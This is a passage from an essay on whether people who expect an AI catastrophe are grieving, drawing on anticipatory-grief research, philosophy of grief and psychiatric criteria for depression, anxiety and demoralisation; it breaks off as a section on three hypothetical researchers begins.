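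The main criticism is that the inventory mixes grief with the hardship of caregiving. A third of the short form is about what people have lost through caregiving itself, according to *Anticipatory grief of spousal and adult children caregivers of people with dementia*. A woman who gave up her job to nurse her father could score high on that part even if she had hardly thought about his death. In *Anticipatory Grief and Associated Factors Among Family Caregivers*, 351 Portuguese caregivers had an average score of 56.9, and those with a heavier burden of care scored higher. Some of that link is expected because the inventory includes questions about burden.

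Low scores are ambiguous too. *Factors affecting anticipatory grief of family carers*, a study of people caring for someone with motor neurone disease, notes that a low score may mean that a person is coping well or is in denial.

The third type adapts questionnaires written for bereaved people, especially those that screen for prolonged grief disorder, which is intense, disabling grief that persists long after a death. For example, a question about yearning for the dead person becomes one about yearning for the patient to be healthy again. The PG-12 is a common version. Researchers can use these questionnaires to ask the same people similar questions before and after the death.

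But this approach assumes that grief takes much the same form before a death as after it, which Fulton and Gottesman denied. It also uses the signs of a disorder whose definition requires a death. Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2021) points out that pre-loss grief is not a clinical diagnosis. A high score before a death shows that someone is suffering, not that they have a disorder. And when a husband yearns for his wife to be well again, he is grieving over her illness more than her future death.

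Anyone giving these questionnaires to AI safety researchers would have to rewrite them first. Many statements assume a diagnosis, a patient or a caregiver's daily work, and a researcher who expects extinction may have none of these. The statements about anger, unfairness and being unable to accept the situation would be fairly easy to adapt. For the rest, someone would have to write new questions about the future, which the existing scales mostly neglect.

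### The dying person's own grief

Dying people also grieve as they come to recognise that they are going to die, which HMP Global Learning Network, a publisher for clinicians, calls "preparatory grief". The publisher says healthcare staff routinely underestimate their patients' distress during this time.

The idea comes mainly from the psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross, who described five stages in 1969: denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance. She was describing people who had learned that they were dying, though people now often apply the stages to the bereaved. *Grief, Bereavement, and Mourning*, a textbook chapter, warns that the order and intensity of the stages vary and that people can go through them more than once.

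Within the stage of depression, Kübler-Ross distinguished sadness over what the patient had already lost to the illness from preparatory grief over the coming separation from everything. A woman with breast cancer might feel the first about her surgery and the second about leaving her children. Singer and colleagues later made a similar division, but their definitions cover only family members and describe a future without the ill person, which that person will not live through.

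Patients and relatives grieve over some of the same events but lose different things. According to *The Role of Advance Care Planning in Cancer Patient and Caregiver Grief*, patients face losing their ability to function, their autonomy, their goals and finally their lives. Caregivers lose a close relationship, which may be part of how they see themselves. They also see less of other people as the work of caring grows, and lose their sense of control because they can't prevent the death.

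A dying man loses everyone he loves at once, while his wife loses one person, however important he is to her. She has to imagine how she will live without him, including where she will find company and whether she can pay the mortgage. Unless he believes in an afterlife, he has no future after death to plan for, but he may worry a great deal about hers. His grief ends when he dies, and she will probably grieve for years afterwards.

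Researchers can interview a widow a year after her husband's death and ask whether her early grief helped her. They can't ask the patient afterward, so they can only judge his preparatory grief by how he lives in the time he has left.

### Both positions at once

*Alzheimer's Disease Caregiver Characteristics and Their Relationship with Anticipatory Grief* describes anticipatory grief as a response to the possible death "of a loved one or of oneself". For someone who expects an AI catastrophe, it is a response to both, because if they are right, they and the people they love may die.

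Neither the patient's position nor the relative's exactly matches that of someone who expects an AI catastrophe. Most dying patients expect their family and friends to outlive them. A relative's anticipatory grief, as Singer and colleagues define it, is about living without the person who dies. If AI killed everyone at the same time, no one would be left to live without the others. The mother who fears for her son is instead sad on his behalf, which the 2022 definitions don't obviously cover. The definitions fit better if AI takes control of the future but leaves people alive, or if some people die well before others.

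Illness-related grief has only a weak counterpart in AI safety. A few people, such as Jiao, have already lost something to AI. But parents who expect their child to die in an AI catastrophe usually have a healthy child whose company they can still enjoy every day. Research on exhausted caregivers is therefore of little use for understanding these parents. Findings about relatives and patients who dread a death while life is still fairly normal are more relevant, although even these people usually know from a diagnosis that the death is coming.

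## Whether one can grieve for a loss that may never happen

A sceptic could believe every word of the personal accounts from AI safety and still deny that they describe grief. The argument has two premises:

1. Grief requires a loss.
2. A catastrophe that has not happened is not a loss.

So people who expect an AI catastrophe are afraid or sad rather than grieving, and they use a stronger word for what they feel. If that is right, research on grief may be of little use in predicting how they will cope, and research on fear would be a better guide.

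### Does grief require a loss?

Taken literally, the first premise is false, since the family wrongly told of a soldier's death does grieve. In *Grief's Rationality, Backward and Forward*, Cholbi (2016) counts such grief as real but thinks it is irrational because it rests on a false belief. The sceptic can revise the premise to say that grief requires the griever to believe that a loss has occurred. This makes the argument stronger, because people who fear an AI catastrophe know that the people they fear losing are still alive.

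The philosopher Donald Gustafson gave a stricter account in 1989, which further supports the sceptic. As Cholbi explains it, Gustafson thought that grief combines a belief with a desire that contradicts it. A widow believes that her husband is dead and wants him not to be. Nothing she does can satisfy that desire while her belief is true, so Gustafson concluded that all grief is irrational. One grieves, he wrote, "just in that there is nothing which can be done". Someone with a P(doom) of 50% believes that humanity may die and wants it to live. Both the belief and the hope are reasonable, so on Gustafson's account she is worried rather than grieving.

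Cholbi replies that people can grieve without the hopeless desire. A devout Christian may grieve for his wife without wishing her back from heaven. A man who agreed with his dying partner to stop her treatment may be devastated by her death without wanting her to be alive and suffering. Mourners also visit graves and tell stories about the dead, which would be strange if they only wanted to undo the death. These examples count against Gustafson's definition, but they don't show that people can grieve over something preventable, since the person has died in each of them.

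Cholbi thinks grief is about the griever's relationship with the dead person, which the death has ended or changed. He calls grief's rationality "backward-looking" because grief is rational when it fits that loss in strength and in kind. In a later book, which *Mourning a death foretold* (McCarroll and Yan, 2024) quotes, he accepts that people can grieve before a death, although his backward-looking account seems to give the sceptic more support. He thinks such grief "merely reflects the human ability to make predictions about the future" and to respond to them emotionally.

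People can't feel some emotions in advance. Ratcliffe and Richardson (2023), in *Grief over Non-Death Losses*, point out that we fear things before they happen, but don't feel relief until afterwards. A student who is sure she will pass her exam in June may be confident in May, but she can't yet be relieved that it is over. Grief, like relief, might only be possible after the event.

Varga and Gallagher, in *Anticipatory-Vicarious Grief*, rely partly on how psychologists use the word "grief". They understand grief broadly, as a response to losing opportunities or parts of one's life that one regards as irreplaceable, including losses that are only anticipated. They admit that this risks stretching the concept too far, though they still exclude some everyday uses, such as "grieving" over lost money. But professional usage is weak evidence because psychologists disagree so much about the term.

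### What someone may already have lost

A better reply to the sceptic is that someone who expects the catastrophe may already have lost the future around which she had built her plans and her sense of who she is, even though the catastrophe has not happened.

Ratcliffe and Richardson develop this idea from a survey about bereavement that ran in 2020 and 2021. Of the 265 respondents, 29 wrote instead about having been unable to have children. Some also described miscarriages or failed fertility treatment, but they mainly grieved over childlessness itself. One called it "the death of a future life". A support network for childless women had directed all 29 women to the survey, so their answers can't show how common such grief is, but they do show that people can feel a profound loss over something they never had.

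Most hopes that come to nothing cause only disappointment. An academic who fails to win a large grant may be miserable for weeks, and someone who accidentally throws away a winning lottery ticket may regret it for years. Ratcliffe and Richardson wouldn't normally call either grief, because neither person had organised a life around the money. But a woman who has always thought of herself as a future mother has to work out who she is when that hope fails.

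McCarroll and Yan think grief after a death is also about lost possibilities. Parents don't usually grieve for the toddler their teenage daughter used to be. That toddler has gone for good, but their daughter has grown up much as they hoped. If she dies, they lose everything that would have come next. Dying people can lose their future in the same way. The doctor Paul Kalanithi wrote that the future he had worked towards for decades evaporated as he waited to hear that he was terminally ill. He was still alive but had already lost the career he had trained for. They quote Ratcliffe's conclusion that "the anticipated loss of possibilities is also an actual loss of possibilities".

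If this is right, the sceptic's second premise is true but the conclusion doesn't follow. The father who once expected to live for thousands of years with the people he loves can no longer look forward to that future, even though AI has not yet harmed any of them.

The sceptic can answer that Kalanithi really had lost his future, whereas this father has only changed his mind. If he is wrong about AI, his daughter's adulthood was never in danger. The objection is serious because Ratcliffe was writing about people who know that someone will soon die. But some losses are real even if the forecast is wrong. A couple who decide against a second child because of AI will not have that child, however well things go. People also need some confidence in the future to train for a long career or to promise a child anything about her twenties, and someone who loses that confidence loses something she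 used every day. Still, a person who has changed no plans, and whose forecast is wrong, is closer to the soldier's family, because the grief, though it may be real, comes from a mistake.

### Three cases

Suppose Maria and her sister Elena have long planned to open a restaurant together when their children leave home in twelve years.

In the first case, Elena has cancer and will certainly die next month, so the sisters will never open the restaurant. Maria can grieve today for the restaurant and for the Christmases they won't have. Anyone who says she is only sad or afraid, not grieving, would have to say the same of every family at a deathbed.

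In the second case, Elena has a heart condition that gives her a 50% chance of dying within ten years. The sisters may well open the restaurant, but Maria can't count on it. If she gives up on the restaurant and retrains as an accountant, she has lost it even if Elena lives to be ninety, and she may grieve over it. If she keeps saving and looking at premises, it is hard to say what she has lost apart from her peace of mind, and "dread" seems a better word than "grief". So of two people facing the same odds, only one may be grieving. Maria may also go back and forth for years, with what psychologists call an ambiguous loss, one that nobody can confirm or complete.

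In the third case, the chance is 1%, which is lower than the risk most middle-aged people already run of dying within ten years. The restaurant is about as likely as before, and if Maria cries when she pictures Elena's funeral, she is afraid of something she knows is unlikely. McCarroll and Yan argue that anticipatory grief requires thinking a loss is likely as well as imagining it. A 1% chance clearly fails that test, and 50% is on the border. Maria could still abandon the restaurant over a 1% risk and grieve for it, but her overreaction would have caused that loss.

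It is harder to tell whether someone who makes a small sacrifice is grieving. Richardson and Millar (2022) argue in *Grief and the non-death losses of Covid-19* that some people may have grieved over apparently minor losses during the pandemic, but generally only as part of grieving for a larger loss. By that standard, someone who stops paying into a pension because of AI may be grieving if the pension was part of an old age he no longer expects to have, but not over the pension alone.

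### Can grief follow probability?

Cholbi thinks that people can grieve too much or too little, but he compares their grief with the value of what they have lost, not with its probability. Multiplying value by probability may be a sensible way to decide how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe, but it is an absurd guide to grief. By that rule, a person with a P(doom) of 20% should feel a fifth of the grief of someone who is certain, and a 1% chance that AI kills all eight billion people deserves as much grief as the certain death of 80 million, roughly the population of Germany. If 80 million people were certain to die next month, they would already have lost their futures, whereas if there is a 1% chance that everyone will die, probably nobody has lost anything.

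How strongly people feel about a possible loss doesn't depend closely on how likely they think it is. McCarroll and Yan think anticipatory grief depends on "mental time travel", or picturing particular scenes from one's own past and future. They cite experiments in which people with more vivid mental imagery felt more emotion, and another in which people who can't form mental images reacted less strongly to frightening stories. None of these experiments was about grief, but they suggest that a parent who can picture a child's empty bedroom may feel more at a 10% chance of catastrophe than a forecaster who thinks in graphs feels at 60%.

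The probability of catastrophe may affect grief more through people's plans than directly. Few people who put it at 5% give up anything important. At 50%, some stop saving or put off having children, and at 95%, little remains of the future they used to plan for. The degree of grief would then depend on what a person had given up and only roughly match the odds. Researchers could test this conjecture by asking people for their P(doom) and which plans they have dropped, and measuring their grief separately.

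Whether someone is grieving also depends on how long the response lasts. Richardson (2024), in *Shared emotion without togetherness*, describes grief as a long process of taking in a loss and adjusting to it. She cites Wittgenstein's remark that it sounds odd to say someone felt deep grief for a second. An evening of tears after reading an alarming forecast is therefore not grief in itself, though it may be part of it. Someone who believes the forecast on Monday and doubts it by Thursday may never believe it for long enough to adjust to the loss.

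### Scheffler's two scenarios

Some people say they are mourning humanity, not just their own plans or families. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has done the most to explain why the end of humanity would matter to people who won't live to see it. In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) asks his audience to suppose that they will each live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after their death. He doesn't believe that we survive death, so by "afterlife" he means that other people go on living after we die.

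Scheffler predicts that most people would feel "profound dismay" if they knew an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after their own death, although it wouldn't shorten their lives. If so, they care about more than their own experiences. He also thinks few people would weigh the end of all love and joy against the end of all torture and misery before deciding whether to be upset, because they want the things they value to last, rather than simply wanting the greatest balance of good over bad.

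One difficulty with the asteroid is that it would kill any friends and children who outlived you. Scheffler therefore adds a second scenario, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone on earth suddenly becomes infertile. Nobody dies early, but nobody is born, and humanity ends when the last person dies of old age. Scheffler thinks people would still be horrified, and their horror couldn't be for anyone who dies young. Timmerman's *Doomsday Needn’t Be So Bad* also discusses this scenario.

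In *Death and the Afterlife*, Samuel Scheffler expects many activities to lose their point if people know that humanity will soon die out. His main example is cancer research, because a cure may take many decades and most of its value lies in the people it would save over the following centuries. He thinks the same is true of much political activism and of many efforts to build or reform institutions. Following P. D. James, he suggests that people might even take less pleasure in music, nature, food and sex. He concludes that humanity's imminent extinction would do far more than our own deaths to undermine our ability to live wholeheartedly.

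Scheffler concedes that nobody can verify these conjectures. People who expect an AI catastrophe are a poor test of them, because most think the catastrophe is avoidable, whereas the people in Scheffler's scenarios know what is coming. Many who expect an AI catastrophe have trouble switching off from work, which doesn't look like apathy, but a preventable extinction makes the work of preventing it more worthwhile. Certain extinction would make cancer research less worthwhile.

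### Objections to Scheffler

Timmerman accepts that people might lose heart, but thinks they would often be wrong to. Most people choose jobs and hobbies that mainly affect people who are already alive. He imagines Alice, an artist carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. She knows that it will melt by dawn and that nobody will photograph it or discuss it afterwards. While carving, she learns that humanity has become infertile. The same guests will still enjoy the sculpture just as much, so Timmerman sees no good reason for her to value it less.

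The example is persuasive for ice sculptures but less so for a playwright who hopes theatres will stage her work in a hundred years. Timmerman grants that reasonable people have different intuitions about this. He also argues that people could make up for what they lost by turning to other meaningful projects, so their lives needn't be worse overall. A cancer researcher could perhaps retrain to care for the dying. This argument is plausible for an infertile generation with decades ahead of it, but weaker for someone who expects everyone to die in five years, because retraining takes time.

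Even so, Timmerman thinks it could be appropriate to lament the end of humanity when that end is not bad overall for anybody. For example, people might lament that the world will contain less good than they had believed. This weakens the link between mourning humanity and being harmed by its end.

Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, agrees with Scheffler that it is reasonable to care about humanity's future, but disagrees about why. Scheffler's main reason, as Metz reads him, is that our lives get much of their meaning from contributing to later generations. Metz thinks the reason is our attachment to humanity. This would explain why a retired bus driver might care whether there are people in 2300, even though nothing he has done will affect them.

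### Mourning humanity and mourning people

Scheffler separates grief for particular people from the rest of his argument. He says horror at the deaths of our loved ones could be so powerful that we would hardly notice our other reactions. The mother in the effective altruism movement, whose feelings are mostly about her son, seems to illustrate this.

Apart from the loss of loved ones, Scheffler largely describes a loss of purpose. Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, a review of his book, calls this demoralisation. His argument therefore implies that people can "mourn humanity" without missing billions of strangers. A man with no family may find that his life's work has lost its point. A mother may be heartbroken about her child even if she thinks her work is as worthwhile as ever.

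Whether the man's reaction is also grief depends on how close a griever must be to what he has lost. Cholbi thinks grief requires at least a minimally intimate relationship, and nobody has one with eight billion people. But Varga and Gallagher think a fan could grieve for the actor Burt Reynolds without having met him, provided Reynolds was an irreplaceable part of how the fan understood himself. By this standard, a researcher who has spent twenty years trying to protect future generations could grieve for humanity, while someone who merely agrees that extinction would be terrible would feel sadness rather than grief.

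### How far the comparison with terminal illness holds

The table sets terminal illness beside an expected AI catastrophe on six features.

| Feature | Terminal illness | Expected AI catastrophe | Effect on the analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Death is almost certain | Estimates run from nearly 0 to nearly 100% | Weakens it, except for people who are nearly certain |
| Date | Doctors can often give a rough one | Forecasts range from a few years to many decades | Weakens it, especially for long timelines |
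| Who dies | One person | Most or all people, or nobody if AI only takes control | Changes the content |
| Survivors | Family and friends | Perhaps none | Changes the content |
| Prevention | Usually impossible | Possible, and some people work on it | Weakens it for people with real influence |
| Blame | Often nobody | Companies, governments, perhaps oneself | Changes the content |

Certainty matters most, because it determines whether a future is already lost or only in danger. The father who puts the chance of a good outcome at 3% or 5% is close to the position of a terminally ill patient. Someone with a P(doom) of 10% is more like a person with a serious but usually curable disease.

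A date matters because it lets people know which plans they have lost. Varga and Gallagher think people do grieve over the certainty that they will die eventually, but usually only faintly. A woman with six months to live knows she will miss her son's wedding next summer, but one who expects a catastrophe sometime in the next thirty years doesn't know whether she will miss his first day at school or his retirement.

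A larger number of deaths means there is more to grieve over, but the feeling is no less like grief. The absence of survivors is more complicated. Varga and Gallagher argue that when people grieve over their own future death, they grieve over the harm it will do to those who depend on them. They think this grief can't be about harm to the person who dies, since the dead don't exist to suffer it. They also reject the reply that death harms people by depriving them of good years, because they can't identify a time at which the dead person is worse off. If they are right, a father whose whole family would die with him can't grieve over his own death in this way, since nobody would be left to miss him.

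But the same reasoning implies that his daughter's death at the age of ten would not harm her, which few parents would accept. Most would say that it deprives her of her adulthood, even if philosophers can't say exactly when the harm occurs. Richardson allows for grief over what the dead person has lost. She imagines a parent who learns of the death of a child she had never expected to see again, perhaps because of an adoption. The parent loses little of her own life with the child and may grieve entirely over what the child has lost. A parent who expects to die alongside a child could grieve in the same way, though one possible use of grieving early, getting used to life without the person, would no longer apply.

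Whether the loss can be prevented is partly a question of certainty, since a loss that people can still prevent is not yet settled. Gustafson's remark that nothing can be done counts most heavily against the analogy here. But for many people in AI safety, the difference is small. A researcher who thinks her career might reduce the risk from 90% to 89.9% is in much the same position as a son who gets his dying father into a drug trial, and the son can clearly be grieving. She may also feel guilty whenever she takes an evening off.

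Blame changes grief without making it less real. Cholbi observes that people grieve differently for the victims of a mass shooting than for someone who dies of heart failure. People who expect an AI catastrophe can name the companies they hold responsible, and some have worked for them. Families of cancer patients often have nobody to blame, so studies of them are a poor guide to the anger and guilt in grief over AI. Research on families bereaved by killings or industrial accidents might be a better guide.

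## Telling grief from depression, anxiety and demoralisation

Someone who cries about AI most evenings, sleeps badly and can't concentrate may be grieving, but depression often causes all three, and anxiety disrupts sleep and concentration too. The distinction matters because depression and anxiety disorders often respond to treatment, while grief seldom needs medication. Other people may have lost their sense of purpose without being depressed or grieving.

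### What the diagnostic manuals require

Clinicians mostly rely on two manuals, the American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5-TR and the World Health Organization's ICD-11. A major depressive episode in the DSM-5-TR means having at least five of nine symptoms during the same two weeks, as a change from how the person was before. UpToDate's *DSM-5-TR diagnostic criteria for a major depressive episode* (2024) gives the full wording. In brief, the symptoms are:

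- depressed mood
- much less interest or pleasure in almost everything
- a marked change in weight or appetite
- sleeping too little or too much
- agitation or slowness that other people can see
- tiredness
- feelings of worthlessness, or excessive guilt
- trouble thinking, concentrating or deciding
- recurrent thoughts of death (beyond a fear of dying) or of suicide

One of the five symptoms must be depressed mood or loss of interest and pleasure. The symptoms must also cause serious distress or get in the way of work or social life. The ICD-11 requires five symptoms out of ten, with the same condition about mood or pleasure, according to *Development and innovation in the ICD-11 chapter*.

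Generalised anxiety disorder involves excessive, hard-to-control worry on most days for at least six months, along with at least three of six other symptoms, such as muscle tension, irritability and poor sleep. Barnhill (2026), in *Generalized Anxiety Disorder*, stresses that people with the disorder worry about many things, such as money, health and car repairs, and that their worries often shift. A researcher who worries constantly about AI and nothing else therefore doesn't fit the diagnosis well. But worry about AI can spread to other concerns, including whether to buy a house and which school to choose.

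Adjustment disorder is a broader diagnosis for people who react badly to an identifiable source of stress. Under the DSM-5-TR, symptoms begin within three months of the stress starting and end within six months of it stopping. They must either be out of proportion to the stress or seriously impair the person's life, and they must not be better explained by another disorder or normal bereavement. *Disorders Specifically Associated With Stress in ICD-11* (Maercker and Eberle, 2022) describes the two main features of the ICD-11 version as distressing preoccupation with the event or its consequences and a failure to adapt, such as being unable to sleep or recover.

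A diagnosis of adjustment disorder could fit some people who expect an AI catastrophe. Barnhill (2026), in *Adjustment Disorders*, says that the stress may be ongoing and may affect a large group of people. But its start would be harder to date than a job loss, because a fear of AI may have grown over ten years of reading.

### Why nobody can have prolonged grief disorder over AI

Grief over an expected AI catastrophe can't be diagnosed as prolonged grief disorder, even if it is ruining the person's life, because both DSM-5-TR and ICD-11 require that someone close to the person has died.

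*Prolonged grief disorder in ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR* (Treml, Linde and colleagues, 2024) compares the two manuals' definitions of the disorder. In the DSM-5-TR, the death must have happened at least 12 months ago. Nearly every day for the past month, the griever must have longed intensely for the dead person or been preoccupied with thoughts of them. The griever must also have at least three of eight further symptoms, which include disbelief, numbness, intense loneliness and a feeling that life is meaningless. The ICD-11 allows the diagnosis after six months and does not require a specific number of further symptoms. Both manuals require that the grief impairs the person's life and clearly exceeds what their culture expects. Of 1,062 bereaved people in Germany, 4.7% met the DSM-5-TR criteria and 5.4% met the ICD-11 criteria.

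The ICD-11 diagnosis of prolonged grief disorder requires that a person has died. Maercker and Eberle note that the death of an animal does not count. A man who couldn't work for two years because he expected his children to die would not qualify while they were alive. If AI killed some people, the survivors could develop the disorder.

The man may still need help. According to Maercker and Eberle, before prolonged grief had its own diagnosis, clinicians mostly mistook it for depression, post-traumatic stress disorder or adjustment disorder, and sometimes gave the wrong treatment. People disabled by grief over AI still run that risk, because no diagnosis describes their grief.

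### The dispute over bereavement and depression

From 1980 to 2013, the DSM told clinicians not to diagnose depression in most people whose symptoms began soon after a loved one's death. Under the last version of this "bereavement exclusion", clinicians could diagnose depression in these people only if the symptoms had lasted more than two months or included severe signs such as suicidal thoughts or a morbid preoccupation with worthlessness. In 2013, the American Psychiatric Association replaced the exclusion with a note that clinicians should consider carefully whether someone responding to a significant loss is also depressed.

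Supporters of the change thought the exclusion had singled out bereavement for no good reason. Iglewicz, Seay and colleagues (2013) point out in *The removal of the bereavement exclusion in the DSM-5* that no other misfortune ruled out the diagnosis. A man who became depressed after losing his job could be diagnosed, but a widower with the same symptoms could not. The psychiatrist Ronald Pies argued that bereavement doesn't protect anyone from depression and often brings it on. According to Kavan and Barone (2014), in *Grief and Major Depression*, supporters also said that depression after a death runs a similar course to other depression and responds to the same treatments.

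Critics feared doctors would diagnose ordinary mourners with depression after only two weeks and prescribe unnecessary drugs. Kavan and Barone cite a study in which people who had a single, brief depressive episode after a death were at no greater risk of later depression. They also cite a review that found no raised risk of suicide among the people the exclusion had covered. In New England Psychologist's *Jury's still out on omission of bereavement exclusion*, the critic Jerome Wakefield says his research shows "beyond a doubt" that removing the exclusion was wrong.

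Lamb, Pies and Zisook illustrate the disagreement with three cases, Mr A, Mr B and Mr C. Wakefield would diagnose depression only in Mr C, though Mr B would also qualify under the old DSM criteria. Pies, Zisook and several others would probably diagnose all three. Since even the old exclusion did not apply to severe cases, the two sides disagree mainly about milder depression in the first weeks after a death.

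The old exclusion applied only to a loved one's death, so it would not have covered someone mourning humanity's future. The note that replaced it includes financial ruin, natural disasters and serious illness among its examples of a significant loss. A clinician could therefore reasonably apply the same caution to a person who has lost the future she had planned for.

### Signs that separate grief from depression

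This problem is harder with dying patients, because their illness can cause weight loss, tiredness and poor sleep. *Identifying and Managing Preparatory Grief and Depression at the End of Life*, a 2002 paper by the American hospice doctors Periyakoil and Hallenbeck, lists signs that might distinguish a dying person's grief from depression. The signs mainly concern the pattern of the patient's mood and what the patient can still enjoy or hope for. A DSM-5 footnote, reprinted in *Major Depressive Disorder*, has a similar list for bereaved people. The table combines the two lists and adds the main difficulty in applying each sign to people who expect an AI catastrophe.

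| Sign | Grief | Depression | Difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Comes in waves, often after a reminder | Persists whatever the person is thinking about | People who work on AI meet reminders all day |
| Pleasure | Remains, sometimes with humour | Largely disappears | Few |
| Thoughts | Longing for what is lost | Self-criticism and general pessimism | A gloomy forecast can look like general pessimism |
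| Self-worth | Usually intact, with regret over particular failings | Worthlessness and self-loathing | People who helped build AI may feel guilty for a reason |
| Hope | Moves to smaller or nearer things | Disappears almost entirely | A high P(doom) can pass for hopelessness about everything |
| Company | Usually comforts | Brings little relief | Friends may dismiss the forecast |
| Death | The dying may think about an earlier death | The person persistently wants to die | Thinking about extinction may be part of the job |

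The ability to feel pleasure is probably the most useful of these signs for someone who expects an AI catastrophe. A father with a P(doom) of 90% has little reason to be hopeful about 2060, but he can still look forward to a football match on Saturday. If he no longer cares about the match, or anything else he used to enjoy, his forecast alone doesn't explain it.

The distinction also matters when prescribing medication. Periyakoil and Hallenbeck thought antidepressants did little or nothing for grieving patients, and that long-term use of benzodiazepines, a type of sedative, could prolong grief. But they wanted doctors to be quick to treat depression because it causes dying people so much suffering.

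### How well the signs work

Periyakoil and Hallenbeck admitted that they lacked evidence for such distinctions. Periyakoil and other colleagues later developed a questionnaire, *The Terminally Ill Grief or Depression Scale (TIGDS)*, in which dying patients mark statements true or false. The grief statements include "I do not want to leave my loved ones" and "I regret not being able to live as long as I'd like to". The depression statements include "I am a total failure" and "Everything seems gray and colorless". A healthy person who expects an AI catastrophe could answer all four as worded.

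They tested the questionnaire on 55 terminally ill inpatients and compared its results with clinicians' agreed judgement. It identified 8 of the 11 patients whom the clinicians considered depressed (73%) and correctly cleared 39 of the other 44 (89%). With only 11 depressed patients, one or two different results would have changed the first figure a good deal. The depression score helped to tell the two groups apart, but the grief score added nothing. This suggests that a clinician should look for depression directly and not assume that a patient who is obviously grieving can't also be depressed.

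Other studies support the distinction between grief and depression, but not every sign on the list. Jacobsen, Zhang and colleagues (2010), in *Distinguishing symptoms of grief and depression*, interviewed 123 people with advanced cancer. A factor analysis separated their grief symptoms from their depression symptoms. Severe grief, but not major depression, was associated with a wish to die. Patients with the top 10% of grief scores had about ten times the odds of wanting to die, although the plausible range was roughly 1 to 95 because this group had only about a dozen people. The result is too imprecise to estimate the risk reliably, but it is a good reason not to dismiss a wish to die as "only grief".

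Hope is a doubtful sign too. *Preparatory grief, psychological distress and hopelessness in advanced cancer patients* (2008) found a correlation of 0.63 between grief and hopelessness in 94 Greek patients. *Assessing Grief in Cancer Care* (Mattson, Henderson and Singh Carlson, 2025) reviewed 15 studies and reports correlations of about the same size between grief and both depression and anxiety. Two scores with that correlation share about 40% of their variation, so grief and depression could still differ substantially, but a single score can't tell them apart. Some of the overlap may also come from the questionnaires, since a question about sadness can count towards either.

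The link between grief and depression or anxiety is weaker in relatives. *The Relationship Between Pre-Loss Grief, Preparedness and Psychological Health Outcomes* studied 299 relatives of people with cancer and found that grief was linked to both, but a model with grief and four other factors explained only 17% of the variation in depression and 22% in anxiety.

*Managing Grief and Depression at the End of Life*, a guide for family doctors, recommends using hopelessness, worthlessness, guilt, loss of pleasure and suicidal thoughts to tell depression from grief. It grades the evidence B, the middle of three grades, but that evidence comes from people with a terminal illness. Healthy AI researchers are easier to assess in one respect, because cancer can't explain their weight loss or exhaustion, though overwork can still explain the exhaustion.

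### Grief and worry

A grieving person treats a loss as settled, while a worried person keeps going over a threat that is still uncertain. *Generalized Anxiety Disorder* (American Psychiatric Association, 2013) describes the disorder's worry as "apprehensive expectation". A woman waiting for biopsy results may search the internet all night for a sign that the lump is harmless. If she learns that the cancer is incurable, she has less to search for, and she may begin to grieve for the years she won't have.

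Someone who expects an AI catastrophe can feel both anxiety and grief in one afternoon. He may read a new safety evaluation to see whether the odds have changed, then walk past his daughter's school and feel that her adulthood is already lost. Singer and colleagues even include worry about the future in their proposed definition of anticipatory grief. In a study of 94 Greek patients, anxiety predicted grief more strongly than hopelessness or depression did.

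Prigerson, Bierhals and colleagues found that the symptoms of severe grief formed a separate group from those of anxiety in 150 widowed people (*Complicated grief as a disorder distinct from bereavement-related depression and anxiety*). But these people knew that their spouses were dead, and grief and worry are probably harder to separate before a loss, especially one that may never come.

Reactions to good news may help distinguish anxiety from grief. If an anxious researcher reads that a model thought to be dangerous has turned out to be safe, she may relax for an hour and then look for flaws in the tests. A grieving researcher may not feel much, because he stopped following the likelihood of a catastrophe some time ago. Nobody has tested this difference in people who expect an AI catastrophe, but therapists could easily ask about it.

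### Demoralisation

Some people expect an AI catastrophe without longing for anything in particular. They no longer see the point of their plans, or they want to help but can't think of anything useful to do. "Demoralisation" may describe their state better than "grief" or "depression".

The psychiatrist Jerome Frank introduced the term "demoralisation" for a state of lost courage, confusion and disheartenment that he thought was common among people seeking psychotherapy. *Modeling of demoralization in breast cancer* describes its hallmark as "subjective incompetence", the feeling that one can't do what a stressful situation demands. David Kissane, who studied cancer patients in palliative care, described a demoralisation syndrome in 2001 and proposed a questionnaire for it in 2004. According to *Demoralization level fluctuated at various time frame of radiotherapy*, its core is a loss of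 meaning and purpose. Neither the DSM nor the ICD lists it as a disorder.

*Depressive Spectrum Disorders in Cancer* explains how the psychiatrist John de Figueiredo separates demoralisation from major depression. Depressed people see the source of their distress in themselves, feel guilty, and lose both pleasure and motivation. Demoralised people see the source outside themselves. They can still enjoy things and still want to act, but are unsure what to do.

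That would fit a researcher who has spent eight years on a method for checking AI systems and now thinks it will never work on the systems that matter. She still enjoys swimming and dinner with friends, and would happily work until midnight on something that might help, but she can't find it. The engineer who quit his anti-ageing company is another possible case, though his doubts about flossing suggest that his difficulty went beyond not knowing what to work towards.

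In cancer patients, demoralisation and depression overlap but often occur separately. *Suicide Risk in Glioblastoma Multiforme* describes a study of 430 patients in which 21% were demoralised and 7% were demoralised and also had a mood or anxiety disorder. About two thirds of the demoralised patients therefore had neither kind of disorder. Demoralised patients were also twice as likely as other patients to have suicidal thoughts, even after the researchers allowed for mental disorders.

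Studies that use questionnaires also find more demoralisation than depression. In *A cross-sectional study on demoralization in prostate cancer patients*, 21.3% of 197 men scored as demoralised and 15.2% as depressed. In *Prevalence and Correlates of Depressive Symptoms among Patients with Cancer*, from Taiwan, 32.5% scored as demoralised and 17.8% as depressed. Different rates don't prove that the conditions are distinct, because the rates depend on where researchers set the cut-off scores and because, in both studies, the more demoralised patients tended to be more depressed. In *Determining psychometric properties of the Persian version of demoralization scale-II*, an Iranian team analysed the questions themselves and found that a statistical model separating the demoralisation questions from those about depression fitted patients' answers acceptably.

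Cancer patients may lose their purpose because they are too ill to work, whereas AI safety researchers are usually healthy but may doubt that their work matters. We can therefore infer little about rates of demoralisation in AI safety researchers from the rates in cancer patients, and Greenberg's survey didn't measure demoralisation separately.

### Three researchers with the same P(doom)

Imagine that Ruth, Colin and Farida each put the probability of an AI catastrophe within fifteen years at 60%. All three sleep badly and have trouble concentrating.

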